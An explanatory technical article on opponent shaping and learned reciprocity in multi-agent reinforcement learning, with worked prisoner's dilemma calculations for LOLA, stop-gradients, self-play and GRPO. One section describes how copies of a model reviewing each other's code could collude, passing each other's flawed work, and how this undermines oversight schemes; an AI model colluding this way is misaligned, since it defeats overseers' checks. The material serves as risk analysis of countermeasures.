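# Learning to shape co-players or treating them as fixed: what each does to learned reciprocity

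## Learning agents, copies and the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies several programs, called agents, learning at the same time in a shared environment. Each agent observes its situation, acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. The rules of a lone learner's environment are usually stable, but an agent among other learners has to adapt to changing conditions because the others also adjust their behaviour, partly in response to that agent. The literature often calls these other agents "opponents", but "co-players" is more accurate because their interests may partly agree.

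In independent learning, each agent, called a naive learner, improves its own results and treats its co-players as a fixed part of the environment. In opponent shaping, an agent considers how its behaviour changes what its co-players learn, and acts to steer their learning to its own benefit. The best-known early shaping method is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). The choice between the two approaches matters most in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but everyone does worse if all of them do. In these dilemmas, shaping agents often learn to cooperate as long as the co-player does too, while naive learners often end up in mutual defection.

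A software agent can also interact with a copy of itself, which is a co-player that runs the same network weights. Self-play is training against copies or against agents that learn by the same method. Copies will be common because developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*). Copies that train together may learn to cooperate, which some designers want and others would like to prevent.

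### Policies, returns and gradients

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into probabilities of taking each action. The weights of a neural network determine the policy in a large system, though a few numbers are enough in a small game. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, usually discounted so that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t as much as one now, for some γ below 1. Foerster and colleagues set γ to 0.96 for the prisoner's dilemma, so a reward of 1 ten rounds ahead adds about 0.66 to the return. The same arithmetic describes a game that continues after each round with probability 0.96 and so lasts 25 rounds on average.

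Most agents improve by gradient ascent. The gradient is a list of slopes, each measuring how fast the return rises as one weight increases, and the agent moves every weight a small step in the direction that increases the return. If the return were −(w − 3)² and the single weight w were 1, the slope would be 4, and a step size of 0.1 would move w to 1.4, closer to the best value of 3.

An agent can seldom calculate that slope directly, because it knows its environment only from the episodes it has played. The policy gradient method estimates the slope from samples. For each action taken, the agent calculates the slope of the logarithm of that action's probability with respect to the weights, multiplies it by the return, and averages the results over many samples. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p = 0.5, earning −1 when it cooperates and 0 when it defects. With respect to p, the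 slope of log p is 2 and the slope of log(1 − p) is −2, so the average is ½ × 2 × (−1) + ½ × (−2) × 0 = −1. Raising p therefore lowers the return, so the agent learns to cooperate less.

Training software finds gradients by automatic differentiation, tracing how each number in a calculation depends on the weights. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat one quantity as a constant. At w = 3, w × w has a value of 9 and a slope of 6; with a stop-gradient on one factor, the value is still 9 but the computed slope is 3. In LOLA, for example, one factor in the update depends on the agent's own weights, but Foerster and colleagues drop that dependence in the backward pass, when the software computes gradients. A naive learner's update likewise holds the co-player's weights constant. In both cases only the calculation changes, and the co-player still responds to what the agent does.

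### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard test for all these methods is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Foerster and colleagues use these payoffs, with the player's own payoff first:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

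Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the co-player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only its own move, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

These particular numbers have a convenient structure. Let a be 1 if the player cooperates and 0 if not, and let b record the co-player's choice in the same way. The player's payoff is then

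2b − a − 2,

which gives −1, −3, 0 and −2 in the four cases. Cooperating costs the player 1 and gives the co-player 2, and neither amount depends on what the other does. An exchange game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) has the same additive form: two people each hold a cap that the other values more, and each decides whether to hand it over. Not every prisoner's dilemma can be split up like this. In the other common set of payoffs (5 for the lone defector, 3 each for cooperation, 1 each for defection, 0 for the lone cooperator), defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector.

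### Policies that remember one round

If the same two players meet repeatedly, each can base its next move on what the other has done. The simplest policies that do this remember only the previous round. Five probabilities fully describe such a policy: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance of doing so after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the table below, the first letter is the player's own last move and the second is the co-player's, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

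| Policy | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extortion, factor 3 | any | 5/7 | 0 | 5/7 | 0 |

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that if the same game repeats indefinitely, a longer memory gives a player no advantage over a co-player who remembers only the previous round.

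Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then repeats the co-player's last move. Because the payoffs are additive, each act of cooperation against tit-for-tat lowers the player's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 2 in the next round, or 2γ after discounting. The player's total return is therefore a constant plus (2γ − 1) for every round of cooperation, with later rounds discounted. Whenever γ exceeds one half, the best reply is to cooperate every time, and at γ = 0.96 each cooperative move has a net value of 0.92. Against a co-player who always defects, the same move lowers the player's payoff by 1 with no later gain.

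The political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on the repeated game helped make tit-for-tat famous, but it is not the best strategy against all opponents. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that performed well in all of them. One weakness of tit-for-tat is that if one of two players using it defects by mistake, they take turns retaliating until another mistake breaks the cycle. A more generous variant avoids this by sometimes forgiving a defection.

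Reciprocity need not be fair. Press and Dyson discovered policies that keep the two players' scores in a fixed relation whatever the co-player does. Under the extortionate ones, the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is always a chosen multiple of the co-player's gain. With the payoffs used here, an extortioner with a factor of 3 never cooperates after the co-player defects, and cooperates with probability 5/7 after the co-player cooperates. Without discounting, the co-player still benefits from cooperating, since each cooperative move lowers its score by 1 but earns back 10/7 on average through the extortioner's response. A co-player that always cooperates averages about −1.57 per round, compared with −2 under mutual defection, while the extortioner averages about −0.71. Tit-for-tat is the special case with a factor of 1.

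Extortion works well against a learner that only follows the gradient of its own score. Press and Dyson simulated such a learner against a fixed extortioner with a factor of 5, using the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs. In all ten runs they plotted, the learner ended up giving the extortioner the highest score the extortioner's policy allowed, 3.94, while scoring 1.59 itself. They had no proof that this always happens. A co-player who suspects that the extortioner might change course can instead refuse, accepting a loss in the hope of better terms. Extortioners also do badly against each other, because once both have defected, neither ever cooperates again. This fits the finding, reviewed in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, that extortion does not last in evolving populations.

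### Why the repeated game has many equilibria

Repeating the game does not encourage cooperation if both players know which round is the last. They have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that cooperation becomes feasible when the players cannot foresee how long the game will go on.

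In that open-ended game, two players who always defect are still in equilibrium, since neither gains by cooperating alone. Two grim-trigger players, who cooperate until the first defection and then always defect, are also in equilibrium if γ is high enough. So are two players who cooperate together in two rounds out of every three, and who each defect for good if the other breaks the pattern. Infinitely many patterns give both players more than −2 per round on average, and the same threat can sustain any of them in equilibrium if γ is high enough. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem.

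Two of the main papers disagree about whether a pair of tit-for-tat players is an equilibrium. Foerster and colleagues count it as a notable one. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, deny that it is one, because the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate always. Both positions are defensible because they apply different standards. The pair is a Nash equilibrium because, while nobody defects, tit-for-tat and constant cooperation produce identical play and equal returns, so neither player can gain by switching. It fails only the stricter requirement that each policy also be the best reply after a defection. This requirement matters somewhat in practice for learning agents, because their policies are partly random and defections do occur. A naive learner facing tit-for-tat then has reason to forgive every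 defection, which gradually weakens its own reciprocity.

The game has so many equilibria that where training ends depends on the starting policies and the learning rule, not on self-interest alone. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that giving agents a memory makes reciprocity possible but does not remove the equilibrium in which both always defect. If a naive learner starts with a co-player that cooperates at random, regardless of earlier moves, cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 1 and brings nothing in return, so its first updates move it towards defection.

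### Reciprocity and the Coin Game

A high joint score is weak evidence that two agents have learned reciprocity, because two unconditional cooperators would score the same. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) defines reciprocity-based cooperation as cooperating if and only if the others do. The paper treats unconditional cooperation as undesirable because it gives a self-interested co-player no reason to cooperate. It also tests its trained agents against a program that always defects, since a reciprocator would defect in response but an unconditional cooperator would keep cooperating.

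The Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich devised, poses the same dilemma in a setting that calls for neural networks. A red and a blue agent move about a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin is in that other agent's colour. By leaving such a coin alone, an agent gives up 1 point and saves its co-player 2, just as in the matrix game. Agents that take every coin average zero. The original board was five squares by five, while Zhao and colleagues use three by three. Cooperating takes a long series of moves, and the board does not show who took which coin earlier, so an agent without memory cannot reciprocate.

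Lerer and Peysakhovich used the game to measure the benefit of reciprocity. They trained one policy to maximise the joint score and another to maximise its own, then wrote a rule that switches between them according to how much the partner has gained by cheating. Pairs of unconditional cooperators scored 68 points per agent, pairs of switching agents 63, and pairs of selfish agents 2. Against a selfish agent, the unconditional cooperator did 58 points worse than another selfish agent would have, and the switching agent did 16 points worse. A partner gained 41 points by cheating the unconditional cooperator and lost 33 by cheating the switching agent. When a selfish learner trained against the switching agent, it learned to cooperate. Foerster and colleagues object that this reciprocity comes from a hand-written rule, and they wanted it to emerge from learning.

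### Reciprocity between copies, wanted and unwanted

Learned reciprocity is considered desirable because many AI agents may come to act for people whose interests partly conflict. Foerster and colleagues expect disastrous outcomes if such agents cannot learn to reciprocate. Hammond and colleagues list social dilemmas among the main sources of conflict between AI systems. They cite a test in which language models shared fisheries, pastures and a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models of the time exhausted the resource in nearly half of all cases. Hammond and colleagues discuss opponent shaping as one of the remedies.

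The same report also treats unwanted cooperation, or collusion, as a danger. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% where two stations competed, and Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude. Collusion could also undermine several methods for keeping AI under control that depend on one system not helping another. These include adversarial training, in which one model searches for another's faults, and oversight schemes in which models check each other's work.

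Suppose an operator has two copies of a model review each other's code. Passing flawed work exposes the reviewer to a small risk of a penalty and gives the copy that wrote it a larger benefit. The copies are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, and the operator wants them to defect by rejecting flawed work. If they played tit-for-tat, each would pass the other's flawed work as long as the other did the same. Copies may cooperate even without a history of favours. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument from decision theory that an agent facing a near-duplicate should cooperate because the duplicate will probably make the same choice.

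Hammond and colleagues found few countermeasures in the literature on pricing algorithms, among them enforcing decentralised learning and intervening in the learning process. Cutting the gradients between copies is one way to intervene. The designer puts a stop-gradient on the copy's behaviour, so that an agent's update ignores how changing its own weights also changes the copy. This takes little effort, but it may not work because it leaves the rewards unchanged. Against a copy that already plays tit-for-tat, cooperation yields (2γ − 1) per round through ordinary rewards, and a learner that treats the copy as fixed can still find that gain.

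## How a training update can credit an agent for its co-player's response

Cutting the gradient between two copies prevents learned reciprocity only if one copy's response reaches the other's update through that gradient. A response can reach the update in four ways. The co-player's policy may stay fixed and react to the agent's moves within an episode, as tit-for-tat does. The agent may predict the learning step the co-player takes after the episode and differentiate through it. If the co-player is a copy, any change to the agent's weights also changes the co-player. And if the agent keeps earning reward after the co-player has learned, training can credit that later reward to the agent's earlier moves.

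| Route | What the co-player responds to | How the response enters the update | Does a stop-gradient on the co-player's parameters remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction within the episode | The agent's earlier moves | Rewards from later rounds | No |
| Learning step | The agent's current policy | A derivative of the predicted step | Yes |
| Shared weights | The agent's weights themselves | A derivative of the copy's action probabilities | Yes |
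| Later reward | The moves the co-player learned from | Rewards from later episodes | No |

A stop-gradient can remove a route only where the update contains a derivative of the co-player's behaviour. Credit for the co-player's reactions and for later rewards comes through the reward values the agent collected, so there is no derivative to cut. However, a co-player can react only if it has memory, and later rewards count only if the agent's return extends past the co-player's update, which it does not in ordinary training.

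### Why sampled rewards need no derivative

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives the general rule. It describes a calculation as a network of quantities, some computed from others by a formula and the rest drawn at random. To estimate how the expected reward changes with a weight, the rule uses every random draw whose probabilities depend on that weight by formulas alone. It multiplies the slope of each such draw's log-probability by all the reward that comes after the draw, then adds the results. Anything that depends on the weight only through an earlier draw needs no derivative, and its probabilities need not be known.

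An agent's weights affect the co-player's reply through the agent's move, which is randomly sampled. The reply can therefore be treated as part of the environment's dynamics, and the agent can learn from the reply's effects without a model of how the co-player responds.

Tit-for-tat shows this in numbers. In the earlier example of a policy gradient, an agent that cooperated half the time earned −1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and the estimated slope was −1. Now let the return include the next round, without discounting. Cooperating still costs 1, but tit-for-tat answers with a cooperative move worth 2, so the return for cooperating is +1. The estimate becomes

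½ × 2 × 1 + ½ × (−2) × 0 = +1,

and the agent learns to cooperate. At no point does the calculation differentiate tit-for-tat. Ending the return after one round would bring the slope back to −1, and so would a co-player that forgets the last move, but a stop-gradient on the co-player leaves it at +1.

*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque et al., 2024) expresses the same point as a formula. It starts by multiplying the agent's advantage, which measures how much better than expected a move turned out, by the log-probabilities of both players' moves. It then marks the co-player's part as zero, because the co-player's policy does not depend on the agent's weights. This removes a derivative, but the co-player's reaction still affects the update because the advantage already includes it. *LOQA* then replaces the co-player's policy with an estimate based on the returns the co-player can expect from each action.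 The agent's behaviour influences those returns, so the co-player's part is no longer zero and the update gains a shaping term.

A sequence model, a network that reads the history of play before each move, may adapt so much during one episode that it is in effect learning. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained such models against a varied set of co-players and found that they learned to work out a best response to whichever co-player they faced, within the episode. This adaptation changes no weights during play, so a stop-gradient on the co-player's learning step does not affect it.

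### One round: a copy and a learner give different slopes

The single prisoner's dilemma separates shared weights from the learning step, because reactions are impossible in it. Let agent 1 cooperate with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. With the payoffs used so far, their expected payoffs are

J1 = 2q − p − 2 and J2 = 2p − q − 2.

An independent learner holds q fixed. The slope of J1 in p is then −1 and agent 1 learns to defect.

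If agent 2 is a copy, q equals p, so J = p − 2. The slope is now +1, so the agent learns to cooperate. This slope is the sum of the independent learner's −1 and a shared-weight term of +2, which arises because raising p also raises the copy's probability of cooperating.

Suppose instead that agent 2 is a separate learner and agent 1 differentiates through agent 2's learning step, as LOLA agents do. Agent 2 changes q by the look-ahead rate η times the slope of J2 in q. That slope is −1, so agent 2's step is −η whatever p is. The shaping term is agent 1's gain per unit of q, which is 2, times the change in agent 2's step per unit of p, which is 0. The term is therefore zero at every look-ahead rate, and agent 1 still learns to defect. Expressing q through a network weight would make the size of agent 2's step depend on q, but still not on p.

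Differentiating through a copy is thus a different operation from differentiating through a co-player's learning, and only the first teaches cooperation in a single round. This difference also holds for the other common set of payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), which is not additive. With these payoffs, J1 is 4q − p − pq + 1, and agent 2's step is −η(1 + p). The more agent 1 cooperates, the faster agent 2 learns to defect, so the shaping term works against cooperation.

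| Slope in p | Payoffs 0, −1, −2, −3 | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-player held fixed | −1 | −(1 + q) |
| Shaping term alone | 0 | −η(4 − p) |
| Co-player is a copy | +1 | 3 − 2p |

In both games, the slope for a copy is positive at every p. This slope is computed as if the two players' choices were a single choice, much like the decision-theoretic argument for cooperating with a near-duplicate. The resulting cooperation is unconditional, though, because a one-round policy has nothing to condition on.

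### Many rounds: when the shaping term favours reciprocity

In the repeated game, agent 1 can make its cooperation depend on what agent 2 did, and its policy then affects what agent 2 learns. A small version of the game shows how. Agent 1 cooperates with probability c + t × (agent 2's last move), where cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0. Here c measures unconditional cooperation and t measures reciprocity, so tit-for-tat has c = 0 and t = 1 after the opening move. Agent 2 cooperates with probability q regardless of history.

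Over a long game agent 1 cooperates in a fraction c + tq of the rounds. Putting this into the payoff formula gives average payoffs per round of

J1 = (2 − t)q − c − 2 and J2 = (2t − 1)q + 2c − 2.

Agent 2's slope in q is 2t − 1, so agent 2 learns to cooperate only if t exceeds one half. This means that each of its cooperative moves must bring, on average, more than half a cooperative move from agent 1 in return. Agent 2 benefits from this reaction within the episode without needing to know agent 1's weights. Discounting raises the threshold for t slightly, to about 0.52 when γ is 0.96.

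If q stays fixed, both kinds of cooperation lower J1. Its slope is −1 in c and −q in t, so an independent learner gives up its unconditional cooperation and its reciprocity together. The slope in t depends on q because agent 1 returns a favour only when agent 2 has done one.

The shaping term changes this balance only for t. Agent 2's predicted step is η(2t − 1), which grows by 2η for each unit of t. Agent 1 gains 2 − t for each unit of q, so the shaping term for t is 2η(2 − t). The shaping term for c is zero, because c adds the same amount to agent 2's payoff whatever agent 2 does. The shaping term therefore favors reciprocity, while unconditional cooperation keeps falling.

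At q = t = 0.5, the total slope in t is

−0.5 + 2η × 1.5 = −0.5 + 3η.

Reciprocity therefore grows only if the look-ahead rate η exceeds 1/6. The slope at this point is −0.2 when η is 0.1 and +0.4 when η is 0.3. With a stop-gradient on agent 2's predicted step, the slope is −0.5 at every look-ahead rate. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) defines this form of the update, in which the agent still anticipates the step but gets no credit for influencing it.

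The threshold is q/(2(2 − t)), so at t = 0.5 it is 1/30 when agent 2 cooperates a tenth of the time and 1/3 when agent 2 always cooperates. It also depends on how the policy is parameterized. If agent 2 sets q by passing a single weight through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps q between 0 and 1, its steps move q much less, and the threshold at t = q = 0.5 rises from 1/6 to 8/3. A look-ahead rate that works for one network may therefore be far too small for another.

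To see what sort of reciprocity the equations lead to, suppose that q = t = 0.5 at the start, agent 1 uses the shaping term, agent 2 learns independently, and both take equal small steps until nothing changes. Unconditional cooperation falls to zero in every case, and the other quantities settle as follows.

| Look-ahead rate η | Final t | Final q | Agent 1's average payoff | Agent 2's average payoff |
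|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent learning) | about 0.15 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −1.55 | −2 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −1.1 | −2 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Even a rate of 0.1 preserves some cooperation. Reciprocity declines at first, but as q falls, reciprocity lowers agent 1's payoff by less, until the shaping term offsets the loss. Agent 2, however, gets no more than it would from mutual defection. At a rate of 7/18, agent 1 would settle at t = 5/7, the extortionate policy with factor 3 from the earlier table of strategies. Agent 1 reaches tit-for-tat only at rates of 0.5 and above.

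That last result arises partly because the prediction is so simple. Once q reaches 1, agent 2 cannot cooperate any more, yet the shaping term keeps rewarding t as if it could. An agent that predicted accurately would have less reason to move from extortion to fair exchange. The example robustly shows that the shaping term favours conditional over unconditional cooperation, but it does not establish how the players divide the gains.

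### Credit for reward earned after the co-player has learned

LOLA accounts for one learning step by a co-player whose update it can calculate. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derives the gradient for the more general case in which every agent updates its policy several times. This gradient multiplies the return earned after the updates by a sum of three terms. The first is the slope of the log-probability of the agent's original behaviour. The second accounts for the agent's influence on its own later policies. The third, the "peer learning" term, accounts for its influence on the other agents' later policies and corresponds to LOLA's shaping term. An earlier method, Meta-PG, omits the peer learning term and so treats the others' learning as something the agent cannot affect.

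Leaving it out can do harm even where cooperation is not at stake. Kim and colleagues use a game in which the agent picks a number x, the opponent picks y, the agent receives xy and the opponent receives −xy. Suppose y starts at 1, both players take one learning step at a rate of 0.5, and only the payoff after that step counts. The agent moves to x + 0.5 and the opponent to 1 − 0.5x, so the payoff is

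(x + 0.5)(1 − 0.5x).

The best starting choice is x = 0.75, which gives a payoff of 0.78. An agent that treats the opponent's new position as fixed calculates a positive slope until x reaches 2. At that point, the opponent's response has reduced the payoff to 0, less than the 0.5 from starting at x = 0. When Kim and colleagues trained agents on this game, Meta-PG's performance likewise got worse over time, while the method with the peer-learning term converged to a winning strategy.

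An update can also include the co-player's learning without the derivative. The term for the agent's original behaviour already multiplies what the agent did before the updates by what it earned after them. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) builds a complete method on this kind of credit. In this method, the agent's return covers a meta-episode, a run of episodes during which the co-player keeps learning. If the agent's early behaviour leads the co-player to learn something useful, later rewards are higher and the update reinforces that behaviour. The co-player's learning is downstream of the agent's sampled moves, so by the rule of Schulman and colleagues it requires no derivative.

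A learning co-player usually updates from a batch of games played in parallel, so a move in one game alters the co-player's later behaviour in all of them. Meulemans and colleagues therefore credit each move with the rest of the reward from its own game, plus the reward from every parallel game after the co-player's next update. In a batch of 100, one move accounts for only about a hundredth of the co-player's update, but that update affects all 100 games, so a method that credits the move only with reward from its own game misses nearly all of this effect.

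The repeated game above shows how later reward accumulates. Suppose agent 1 keeps the same t for N episodes while agent 2 takes a learning step at rate η after each one. At q = t = 0.5, the slope of agent 1's summed return in t is

−N/2 + 3ηN(N − 1)/2,

which is positive when η exceeds 1/(3(N − 1)). With two episodes the threshold is 1/3, higher than LOLA's 1/6, because agent 1 bears the cost of reciprocity twice and benefits from agent 2's learning once. With eleven episodes it is 1/30. In this calculation η is the rate at which agent 2 really learns, whereas in LOLA it is a rate that agent 1 assumes.

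Differentiating through a co-player's learning step and crediting later reward are two ways to measure an agent's influence on that learning. Meulemans and colleagues show that a later version of the LOLA update is a special case of their own update, which they can estimate without differentiating through the co-player. A stop-gradient disables only the first way of measuring influence. To remove the second, a designer has to end the return before the co-player learns.

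### Which log-probabilities multiply which return

For copies, the calculation in terms of p and q has a counterpart that works from sampled games. Call the two positions in the game seats, and let the same network play both. Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Shaping*, give the full gradient of one seat's return under shared weights. It is the average, over sampled games, of

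(seat 1's return) × (slope of the log-probabilities of seat 1's moves + slope of the log-probabilities of seat 2's moves).

Seat 2's moves appear because their probabilities also depend on the shared weights. In ordinary self-play, by contrast, each seat's return multiplies only the log-probabilities of that seat's own moves. The table below shows the calculation for seat 1's return in the single round when the shared policy cooperates half the time, making all four outcomes equally likely. The slope of the log-probability is 2 for cooperating and −2 for defecting.

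| Seat 1, seat 2 | Seat 1's return | Return × seat 1's slope | Return × seat 2's slope | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | −1 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Cooperate, defect | −3 | −6 | +6 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | −2 | +4 | +4 | +8 |
| Average | −1.5 | −1 | +2 | +1 |

The averages match the earlier slopes. Seat 1's own moves contribute −1, as for the independent learner, and the copy's moves contribute the shared-weight term of +2, for a total of +1. Pooling data from both seats under the ordinary rule does not recover the +2 term, because seat 2's return multiplied by seat 2's own slope also averages −1.

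Shared weights alone therefore do not teach copies to cooperate. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) analyzes many agents that use one network, with training that treats each agent's experience as a separate sequence. It proves that the expected update equals the derivative of a randomly chosen agent's reward with respect to its own policy, with all the other agents held at the current policy. If training settles on a policy, no agent could gain by being the only one to change it. In a single prisoner's dilemma that policy is defection, but in the repeated game it could also be tit-for-tat.

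When all players share one set of weights, an agent's "own policy" needs a careful definition. *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (2025) points out that the usual derivative, taken with respect to one player's parameters alone, no longer exists in that case. The paper recovers it by varying one player's strategy at a time and then carrying the result back to the shared weights. Policy gradient code does the same by pairing each return with the moves of the seat that received it. Such code never includes the shared-weight term, so an explicit stop-gradient on the copy changes nothing.

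Current self-play for language models follows the ordinary rule. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' *SPIRAL* (2025), one language model plays both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, and the update multiplies each side's result by the log-probabilities of that side's responses only. The full shared-weight gradient would be useless in these zero-sum games, because the two results always add up to zero and no change to the shared policy can alter that total.

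Aghajohari and colleagues prove that, in symmetric games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, the full gradient of one seat's return points in the same direction as the update from training both seats on the sum of their rewards. In the single round, for example, J1 + J2 is p + q − 4, which rises with both players' cooperation. Including the shared-weight term is therefore equivalent to changing the objective from individual reward to joint reward, and it favours cooperation for the same reason.

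They add this gradient on purpose, to make agents cooperate with themselves. They mainly train the agent against an opponent that approximates the best response to it. Combining the two produced tit-for-tat in a six-round repeated prisoner's dilemma. Without the self-play gradient, agents still learned to mirror the co-player's last move but opened with defection, so two of them would never start cooperating.

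Some training methods reverse the sign of the copy's contribution instead of just dropping it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard way to train language models, samples several responses to a prompt and scores each one against the group's average reward. This is harmless when each reward depends on only one response. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that when a response also affects the others' rewards, the expected update follows the response's own reward plus α times its effect on the rest of the group. The true gradient of the group's average reward has α = 1, and a plain policy gradient without the group average has α = 0. For GRPO with K responses, α is −1/(K − 1), so training penalises a response for helping the others.

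Gao and colleagues studied rewards for diversity, not social dilemmas, but their theorem covers any reward that treats the other members of the group alike. Let the group consist of copies in a prisoner's dilemma, each paired with every other and receiving its average payoff. Cooperating costs the cooperator 1 and brings the others 2 in total, so the slope in p is

−1 + 2α.

The true gradient gives +1 and the plain policy gradient −1, as before. GRPO gives −3 with two copies and about −1.67 with four, approaching −1 as the group grows. With the same step size, a pair of copies trained with GRPO would learn to defect three times as fast as independent learners. This happens only if the copies that play each other also form the group whose average GRPO subtracts. If each response in the group comes from a separate game against a separate opponent, no response affects the others' rewards. The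 term multiplied by α then contributes nothing, and the update is the same as in ordinary self-play except for its scale.

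## LOLA with and without the gradient through the co-player's learning step

The most direct test of the shaping term is to train agents with and without it, keeping everything else the same. LOLA includes the term. LookAhead, an older method, predicts the same learning step by the co-player but removes the term by putting a stop-gradient on the prediction. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents mostly learn tit-for-tat, while pairs of LookAhead agents mostly defect.

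### From a naive step to LOLA's update

Let J1(w1, w2) be agent 1's expected return when the two agents have weights w1 and w2, and let ∇₁ and ∇₂ stand for the gradients with respect to w1 and w2. A naive learner changes w1 by δ∇₁J1, where δ is its step size. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the return it will get after the co-player has taken one naive step:

J1(w1, w2 + Δw2), where Δw2 = η∇₂J2(w1, w2).

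Here η is the look-ahead rate. The predicted step Δw2 depends on w1, because what the co-player learns depends on how agent 1 plays. Foerster and colleagues simplify the objective with a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats J1 as a straight line over the length of the step:

J1(w1, w2) + Δw2 · ∇₂J1(w1, w2).

The gradient of this expression with respect to w1 has three terms.

| Term | Formula | What it measures |
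|---|---|---|
| Naive | ∇₁J1 | The effect of agent 1's change on its return if the co-player stays put |
| Anticipation | (∇₁∇₂J1)Δw2 | How the naive slope will differ once the co-player has moved |
| Shaping | η(∇₁∇₂J2)∇₂J1 | How agent 1's change alters the co-player's step, times what that alteration is worth to agent 1 |

Foerster and colleagues wanted to study influence on the co-player's learning, so they dropped the anticipation term. Their rule changes w1 by

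δ∇₁J1 + δη(∇₁∇₂J2)∇₂J1.

Most later work, including that of Letcher and colleagues, keeps all three terms and still calls the result LOLA.

Each term can be calculated in the small repeated game used earlier. Agent 1 reciprocates a cooperative move with probability t, agent 2 cooperates with probability q, and agent 2's predicted step is η(2t − 1). Take t = 0.8, q = 0.5 and η = 0.4. The naive slope in t is −q, or −0.5. The anticipation term is −0.24, because agent 2 will probably cooperate more after its step and agent 1 will then have more cooperative moves to reciprocate. The shaping term is 2η(2 − t), or +0.96. The slope is therefore +0.46 under the original LOLA rule, which leaves out the anticipation term, and +0.22 with all three terms. Without the shaping term it is −0.74, lower than a naive learner's.

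### Estimating the shaping term from play

In a small game a program can calculate these derivatives exactly. In a larger one it has to estimate them from episodes, and the difficult part is ∇₁∇₂J2, which has an entry for every pairing of one of agent 1's weights with one of agent 2's. Because the two agents draw their moves independently, Foerster and colleagues can estimate it by averaging, over many episodes, the product

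(agent 2's return) × (slope of the log-probabilities of agent 1's moves) × (slope of the log-probabilities of agent 2's moves).

They reduce the noise by multiplying each of agent 2's rewards only by moves made up to that round. The average is still exact.

Two rounds are enough to see how this product detects reciprocity. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability q, and agent 1 then returns the favour with probability t, which is worth 2 to agent 2. Both things happen with probability qt. The slopes of log q and log t are 1/q and 1/t, so the average is

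2 × (1/q) × (1/t) × qt = 2,

and agent 2's other rewards contribute nothing on average. This matches the formula for agent 2's slope, 2t − 1, which rises by 2 for each unit of t.

The estimator needs the co-player's rewards and weights. A rival is unlikely to share its weights, so Foerster and colleagues also built a version that infers them. Agent 1 fits a model network to the co-player's observed moves, choosing the weights that make those moves most probable, and uses these weights in place of the real ones. It keeps refitting the model to recent play because the co-player is changing. The real weights can't be determined exactly from behaviour, since many different settings of a neural network produce the same behaviour.

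### Results in the repeated dilemma

Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of each kind on the repeated dilemma with γ at 0.96. Each agent remembered one round, and its policy consisted of five probabilities. The reward column below gives the discounted average per step, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Pair | Gradients | Tit-for-tat | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
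| Two naive learners | Exact | 20.8% | −1.98 (0.14) |
| Two LOLA agents | Exact | 81.0% | −1.06 (0.19) |
| Two naive learners | Sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 (0.00) |
| Two LOLA agents | Sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 (0.34) |

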